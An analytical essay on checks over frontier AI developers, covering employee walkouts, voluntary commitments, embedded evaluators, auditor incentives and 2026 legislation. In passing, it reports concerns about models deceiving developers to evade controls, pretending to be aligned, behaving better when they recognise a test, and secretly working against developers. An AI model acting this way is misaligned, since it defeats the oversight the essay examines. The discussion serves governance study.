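A board can control a company's name, bank accounts, contracts and models, but it cannot force anyone to work there. In November 2023, an OpenAI employee who resigned alone would have given up a well-paid job and achieved little. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made leaving much less risky, and a public letter let employees see how many colleagues were ready to go. As more people signed, staying became the riskier choice, because anyone who stayed might end up at a company with hardly anyone left. The directors kept all their legal powers, but they stood to lose almost all of the company's employees.

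Suppliers can have the same effect without threatening anyone. Rijo describes how Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly fees for chips that Anthropic leases. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives. If the trust's directors held back a model for a year, revenue might miss Google's targets and Anthropic might not get the money. Anthropic removed those targets from the published contracts, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a delay it could afford. Its cash would cover a short delay, but a long one would give the directors a financial reason to release the model, even without pressure from Google.

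The founders can also leave, as all seven left OpenAI in 2020. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other six might follow him with much of the staff. The Class F share would then disappear and the trust would have full control, but the company would have lost many of the people who knew how to build its models. Trustees who foresee this have a reason not to challenge Amodei, so their power may be weakest in the kind of dispute Anthropic created it for.

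Employees can also leave in protest when they think their company is being careless. Fortune reports that some of OpenAI's prominent safety researchers eventually left after the crisis, but a company can replace a few specialists more easily than 770 people. The threat to leave therefore helps whichever side most of the staff support. Employees who own shares and believe in what they are building will often side with the executive who wants to release it.

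A power to halt one release is easier to use than a power to dismiss a chief executive, because the staff only have to accept a delay, not the loss of their leader. Kolter's committee may therefore be a stronger check than the 2023 board was, although the board had far more formal authority. The committee would also be more likely to keep the staff's support if it explained its reasons, which the 2023 board did only vaguely. But if it repeatedly halted releases, employees might start considering offers from rivals again. The memorandum binds only OpenAI, so they could escape it by changing employers, which would be harder to do with a law that applied to every developer in the country.

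## Voluntary commitments, outside audits and private verifiers

Even without a law requiring it, a company can make promises to outsiders or let them check its work. These arrangements differ mainly in how easily the company can get out of them. It can break a promise and suffer some embarrassment, rewrite a safety policy it has published, or replace an auditor it has hired. It would have a harder time quietly removing an evaluator who works in its offices and can publish without permission. If the law required approval from a government-licensed verifier, the company could not legally release a model without it.

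### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden, and eight more companies joined them in September. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders search their models for flaws before release, to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. In July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to sign (The White House, 2024). The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

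*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed doing to meet the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven may have protected their weights and kept the details secret for good reasons, but outsiders had no way of knowing whether they had met this commitment.

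### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish *safety frameworks*, policies that specify the safeguards each dangerous capability triggers. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen companies had published one by that spring. Other signatories missed the deadline without penalty.

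A framework is more useful than a general promise because outsiders can compare it with the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade among eight companies, a C+. No company got more than a D for its preparations to keep control of future systems far more capable than today's. The institute isn't neutral, but much of its panel's evidence came from the companies' own documents.

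A company can also change a framework that becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still expects to delay a dangerous model if the company has a significant lead, and it promised regular risk reports.

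Anthropic's reasoning fits the race described earlier, but the company already knew it had rivals when it made the pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation. In its defence, a company that doesn't expect to keep a promise is right to withdraw it openly before it comes due.

The risk reports have given critics something to examine. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating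 it. METR could not make Anthropic change anything, but it could tell the public that the argument was weak.

### Slowing down together

A developer that won't pause alone might pause if its rivals did too. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

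In September Amodei proposed an order in which to do this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps:

1. Every frontier developer takes in *embedded evaluators*, outside examiners who work inside the company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
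2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that each side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers. The evaluators also matter to the later steps, because a developer is unlikely to agree to wait if it can't see whether its rivals are waiting. Amodei also thought legislation would take too long to rely on alone, so he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

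The second step soon drew an antitrust lawsuit. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported the essay on the day it appeared. Four people who pay for chatbots then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that they accept that any one company may slow down for safety and object only to companies agreeing to do so.

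They have a strong precedent. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled that the law does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

The plaintiffs may still lose, because they have to prove an agreement, and an executive who praises an essay hasn't necessarily agreed to do anything. Common safety standards are also easier to defend in court than a common speed limit, since they don't have to reduce what customers get. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. A waiver from the executive branch might protect the companies from federal prosecutors, but subscribers could still sue. Reliable protection would require an exemption passed by Congress.

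The objection to private agreements is substantive, because companies that can agree on a safe speed for AI development could also set the speed to suit their profits, and the public would struggle to tell which they had done.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation and proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier in general. He still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

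### Why one industry policed itself better than another

Amodei also believes good practice can spread between companies without a law or an agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages, and he calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that recruits have a reason to say what a new employer wants to hear. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set its example, which encourages others to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

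The chemical industry tried to raise its own standards after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety. In the early years, outsiders did not check whether members followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, using figures that American plants must report to the government. Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Companies could apparently benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner plants.

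The programme did better with accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an accident damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, AI developers might co-operate well on preventing thefts of their models, which would hurt them directly, but less well on dangers that fall mostly on outsiders.

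American nuclear operators had stronger reasons to change. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. The ratings aren't public, but the industry's chief executives learn them in front of one another, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so strongly that its top executives soon left.

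Peer pressure alone had not been enough at Peach Bottom. Operators took INPO's criticism much more seriously once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant. They also had a common interest in safety, since another meltdown anywhere in the country could have ended nuclear power nationwide. And because most of them supplied electricity in separate territories, they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers. INPO, unlike Responsible Care, had no comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement in nuclear safety it caused.

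AI developers have only the second of these advantages, the common interest, and only in part. The July intrusions at OpenAI put pressure on the whole industry, and Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. But developers compete for the same customers and engineers, so a company that admits a weakness helps its rivals. Also, no insurer sets their premiums by a common safety rating, and no American regulator has routine power to shut down a dangerous training run.

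### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 did not create such a regulator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

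The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, these controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks this too. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

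These duties do not require a company to show an audit to the government or the public. The Accord also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. If an auditor found a serious fault and the committee ignored it, outsiders might never find out. The committee's power also varies by company, since Zuckerberg can vote out Meta's directors but Amodei cannot remove the directors Anthropic's trust has chosen.

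The Accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that by 31 December 2026 the companies would form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce a process for stopping models from getting into systems unexpectedly. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but said only that they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

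These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could still meet the deadline with a weak audit by choosing a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow task. Detailed common standards would leave companies less freedom, and they have promised to meet regularly to agree on them. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and several state legislatures and Congress were already considering or passing their own audit rules.

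### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in 473 factories, in which the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

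The researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | Who receives the report |
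|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old system** | The factory | The factory | Nobody routinely | The state regulator |
| **Gujarat, new system** | Chance | A central pool | A second team, in a sample of factories | The state regulator |
| **The Accord** | The AI company | The AI company | Nobody outside the company | A committee of the company's board |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made them up to suit the factory. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Factories polluted less in response, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones. Many of the auditors worked under both systems, so the improvement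 didn't come from hiring more honest people.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who controls the next contract. AI companies under the Accord choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, but the AI auditors have no regulator to report to. The factories probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, so better auditing alone might have achieved much less.

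Some features of the experiment would be hard to copy. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the soot in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluators of AI disagree about what to measure, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Random assignment also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can currently examine a frontier model in depth. The easiest feature to copy would be the repeat check, in which a second evaluator re-examines some of the first one's findings.

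### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

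Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic holds that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. Access must include information about how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work.

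Publication was the hardest issue to settle. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If METR objects, readers will know that something is missing, which gives Anthropic a reason not to remove too much.

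Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is still developing a middle level, at which evaluators will get more information and won't need approval. Experts told Reuters they worried about evaluators' independence because Anthropic decides who reaches which level. An evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

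OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each evaluator's task. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

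According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on site for six weeks and study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Six weeks may be enough to find flaws in the tests but, unlike a permanent placement, it isn't enough to see whether the company keeps its rules when a release date approaches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. He also observes that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the pledge, which makes it look as if the company was retreating to the weaker commitment. OpenAI has called the pilot only a first phase, so it could still widen access.

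Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't send them away. METR can only publish, and Anthropic could decide not to continue the embedding as long as it is voluntary. METR is protected mostly by how bad it would look for Anthropic to end the arrangement after a critical report. Investors might also reasonably wonder what the company wanted to hide.

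The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private and publish on time, and that they be open about limits on access. Private interviews could be especially valuable, because an evaluator who hears only from managers depends on them as much as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

### Licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving private checkers legal force. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so one of the two has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Their scheme works in stages:

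1. A government decides what results it wants, such as an upper limit on how often AI agents may break into outside systems.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods would achieve those results.
3. It requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but lets each company choose which one.
4. The private regulators set detailed requirements for their clients and compete with one another on cost and quality.
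5. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the results, and takes away the licences of those that don't.

A developer couldn't escape this system by changing its policy or dismissing its auditor, because it would then need another licensed regulator. Private regulators could also pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer. They could update a test in weeks, while a legislature would need years, and the government would have to judge only the results.

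A government can't easily judge private regulators by their results when the harm is rare. Suppose one regulator lets through models that carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, while another keeps the risk to 0.1 percent. The first would still have about a 95 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99.5 percent. A government that looked only at their records would probably see no difference. It would have to count smaller incidents or examine the regulators' methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

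California's legislators have considered two versions of the idea. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Supporters call these bodies *independent verification organisations*. Certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A less ambitious bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and receive complaints about misconduct. Crowell & Moring report that by October 2026 California had enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

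The legal defence in SB 813 would have encouraged developers to seek certification without requiring it. But it would also have made a certificate valuable even if the checks behind it weren't thorough. If a verifier wrongly certified a dangerous model, people harmed by the model could have found it harder to win compensation than if nobody had checked it.

### Why verifiers might compete to be lenient

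When companies choose their own verifier, they may choose the one most likely to approve them. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and could take their business to a competitor. The agencies gave their highest rating to many securities that later collapsed.

The threat of losing its licence will keep a verifier honest only if the government is likely enough to catch it. Suppose a verifier has n clients that each pay the same fee, and one will leave unless the verifier approves an unsafe model. If the verifier refuses, it keeps n − 1 fees. If it approves, it keeps all n fees unless the government finds out, which happens with probability p and costs the verifier its licence and every client. It therefore expects n(1 − p) fees from approving, which is more than n − 1 whenever p is less than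 1/n.

A verifier with five clients would refuse if the government detected more than 20 percent of bad approvals. But a verifier with a single client would always do better by approving, since it would lose its only fee by refusing. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if several verifiers competed for them, each might have only one or two clients. The licence would then be worth less, and the threat of losing it would be a weaker deterrent. A fine could make up for this. If the government detected one bad approval in ten, the fine for a verifier with one client would have to be more than nine times its fee. Real verifiers also care about their reputation and their consciences, so some would refuse anyway, but a developer needs to find only one that would approve.

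In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market that pays verifiers a bounty for each fault they find. They found that these bounties can fail because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the verifiers are looking, and verifiers then have little reason to invest in better methods. They recommend paying verifiers by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

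Gujarat solved this by taking the choice of auditor away from the company. A verifier that a public body assigns and pays doesn't lose a fee by refusing to approve a model, so even a small chance of being caught would deter it from wrongly approving one. If there are few qualified verifiers, the public body might have to rotate them among developers instead of drawing lots, and forbid them to take jobs with a developer they had recently examined. It would also need its own staff who could tell when a verifier had missed something.

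## Regulators: what the law lets public authorities do

A public body can assign verifiers to AI companies, or stop a release, only if a law gives it the power. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the US Congress had not by early December 2026. Legal tools range from requiring developers to publish information to ordering them to shut a model down. Stricter tools leave developers less choice, but regulators need more information, and need it sooner, to use them well.

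### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But they can still rewrite the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore didn't stop Anthropic in February from dropping its pledge to pause.

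Disclosure requires little work from a regulator, which mainly has to compare what a company published with what it did. But disclosure alone does little to change a developer's decision. Anthropic's revenue was about $5 million an hour in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum penalty equals roughly 12 minutes of revenue. The lone developer in the earlier example gained 4 from an early release and bore 2 of the harm, for a net gain of 2. Publishing its risk assessment would stop it only if angry customers, investors or employees then caused it to lose more than 2.

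Incident reporting laws require companies to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it probably didn't qualify on that ground. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make loss of control a reportable incident even without an injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's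 *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

### Audits and liability

Tam reports that Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that expects an audit has a reason to make its practice match its paperwork. The regulator doesn't have to examine models itself, but it must be able to recognise a poor audit. Otherwise, the developer can hire a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

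The FRONTIER Act would also require annual audits. As introduced, the requirement would cover companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Counting spending as well as revenue helps to cover a developer that spends billions on a model before it has sold much, which California's revenue threshold could miss.

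Liability requires the least advance knowledge from public authorities, because a court judges harm that has already happened and the victim brings the evidence. It makes a developer weigh harm to outsiders before a release, but only up to the amount the company could pay. American victims often have to prove negligence, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

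EU countries must apply a revised product liability directive from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. But only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital that lost its records to an AI agent would have to use other law.

### Safety standards

A safety standard sets what a developer must achieve or do, whereas a disclosure law lets the company choose its own measures and report them. The EU's AI Act sets safety standards in broad terms. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, so it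 must show in some other way that it meets its duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and ask for access to the source code. If a test raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of the first nine months' revenue alone would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

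By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. It must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine, so a fine this early would be surprising. It may also hold talks with a developer before demanding any measure, and those talks could change how the developer tests a model without leading to a public decision. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

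To set and enforce a standard, a regulator must know which precautions work and be able to tell whether a company took them. California may soon attempt both. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards and to require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature would still have to pass them.

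### Approval before release

Under a disclosure law, a developer can release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it, whereas an approval law requires a regulator to agree first. So if the evidence is unclear, an approval law makes the developer wait and keep testing instead of leaving the public to bear the risk.

If models need a regulator's approval before release, the regulator's tests must be very accurate. Suppose 1 in 20 models is too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones. Of 200 models, the regulator would block 9 dangerous ones and 19 safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether releasing one dangerous model would do more harm than delaying about two safe ones. The regulator could shorten the delays by retesting blocked models quickly, but only if it had enough skilled staff.

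The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in November, would have the National Security Agency review the most powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an agency with too few testers would let models through before finishing their reviews. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the bill's co-sponsor, wants the government to do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

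Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company valued at $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress before doing business and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need permission before release. A charter would give public authorities power over all of a company's conduct, including who sits on its board. But Jayapal hasn't yet defined "AI company", and Congress might never close a company over one bad model because the penalty is so drastic.

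### Orders to stop

An order to stop can apply to a model that is already running. A developer subject to such an order must stay able to shut its model down and can't assume that revenue from the model will continue. The regulator must know about the danger in time to act. If the developer has published the model's weights, an order can stop further distribution but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

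Lawmakers also have to decide how much proof an order requires and who judges it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would set a high bar. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

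Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. In June, the Commerce Department needed only a letter to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing a repeat, but requiring a judge's approval is also a reasonable protection against an official who suspends a model out of spite. The high threshold for harm is harder to defend, because an agent that broke into a hundred companies and did $5 million of damage to each would cause only half the harm the draft requires. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than what other developers had offered, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

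### Four bills and a divided government

The FRONTIER Act and three other bills contain the main proposals in Congress for stopping a frontier model. The comparison below draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Crowell & Moring, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It refers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, as CAISI.

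| Bill | Regulator | Trigger | Power to block | State law | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, revised | New Commerce Department office | As introduced, training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Stronger state laws survive | As introduced, main rules due in 180 days |
| **SAFE AI Act**, draft | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Deployment inside or outside the company | The Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
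| **MONITOR Act** | New Commerce Department regulator | Release of an advanced model | No release without approval | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Homeland Security Department | Serious incident with a system that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Order to slow or shut down the system | Sponsor opposes a federal ceiling | Rules due in 90 days |

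The bills differ most in who examines the models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. The Kill Switch Act depends mainly on incident reports, which companies would have 15 days to file. If its revenue test applies to each model separately, the Act would not cover a new model in its first year on sale, because the model would have earned nothing the year before.

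Defying the Kill Switch Act could also be cheaper for a company than obeying it. The penalty for ignoring an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $122 million a day. If one model brought in most of that revenue, keeping it running would bring in more than the maximum penalty, unless a court stepped in or customers left.

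#### Limits on pace

Of the four, only the SAFE AI Act would directly limit the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require them to keep a given level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. A Homeland Security order under the Kill Switch Act could slow a system down, but only after an incident.

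A limit on capabilities needs a measure that companies can't easily game. OpenAI's figures suggest that perplexity would miss much of what later training adds. Computing power is easier to count, but CAISI would need to count all of a company's research computing, because when OpenAI took computing away from Astra-class models in August, it moved most of it to other models.

Several other proposals would limit the pace of AI development. The California recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. According to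 Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to break into secured systems. Developers already report both abilities in current models, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how many of the definition's criteria a model must meet.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. Even if it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

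#### After the elections

None of the four bills had become law by early December, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, hoped to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the original FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Trahan then rewrote the bill, and its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the only bipartisan proposal among the three new Commerce Department schemes.

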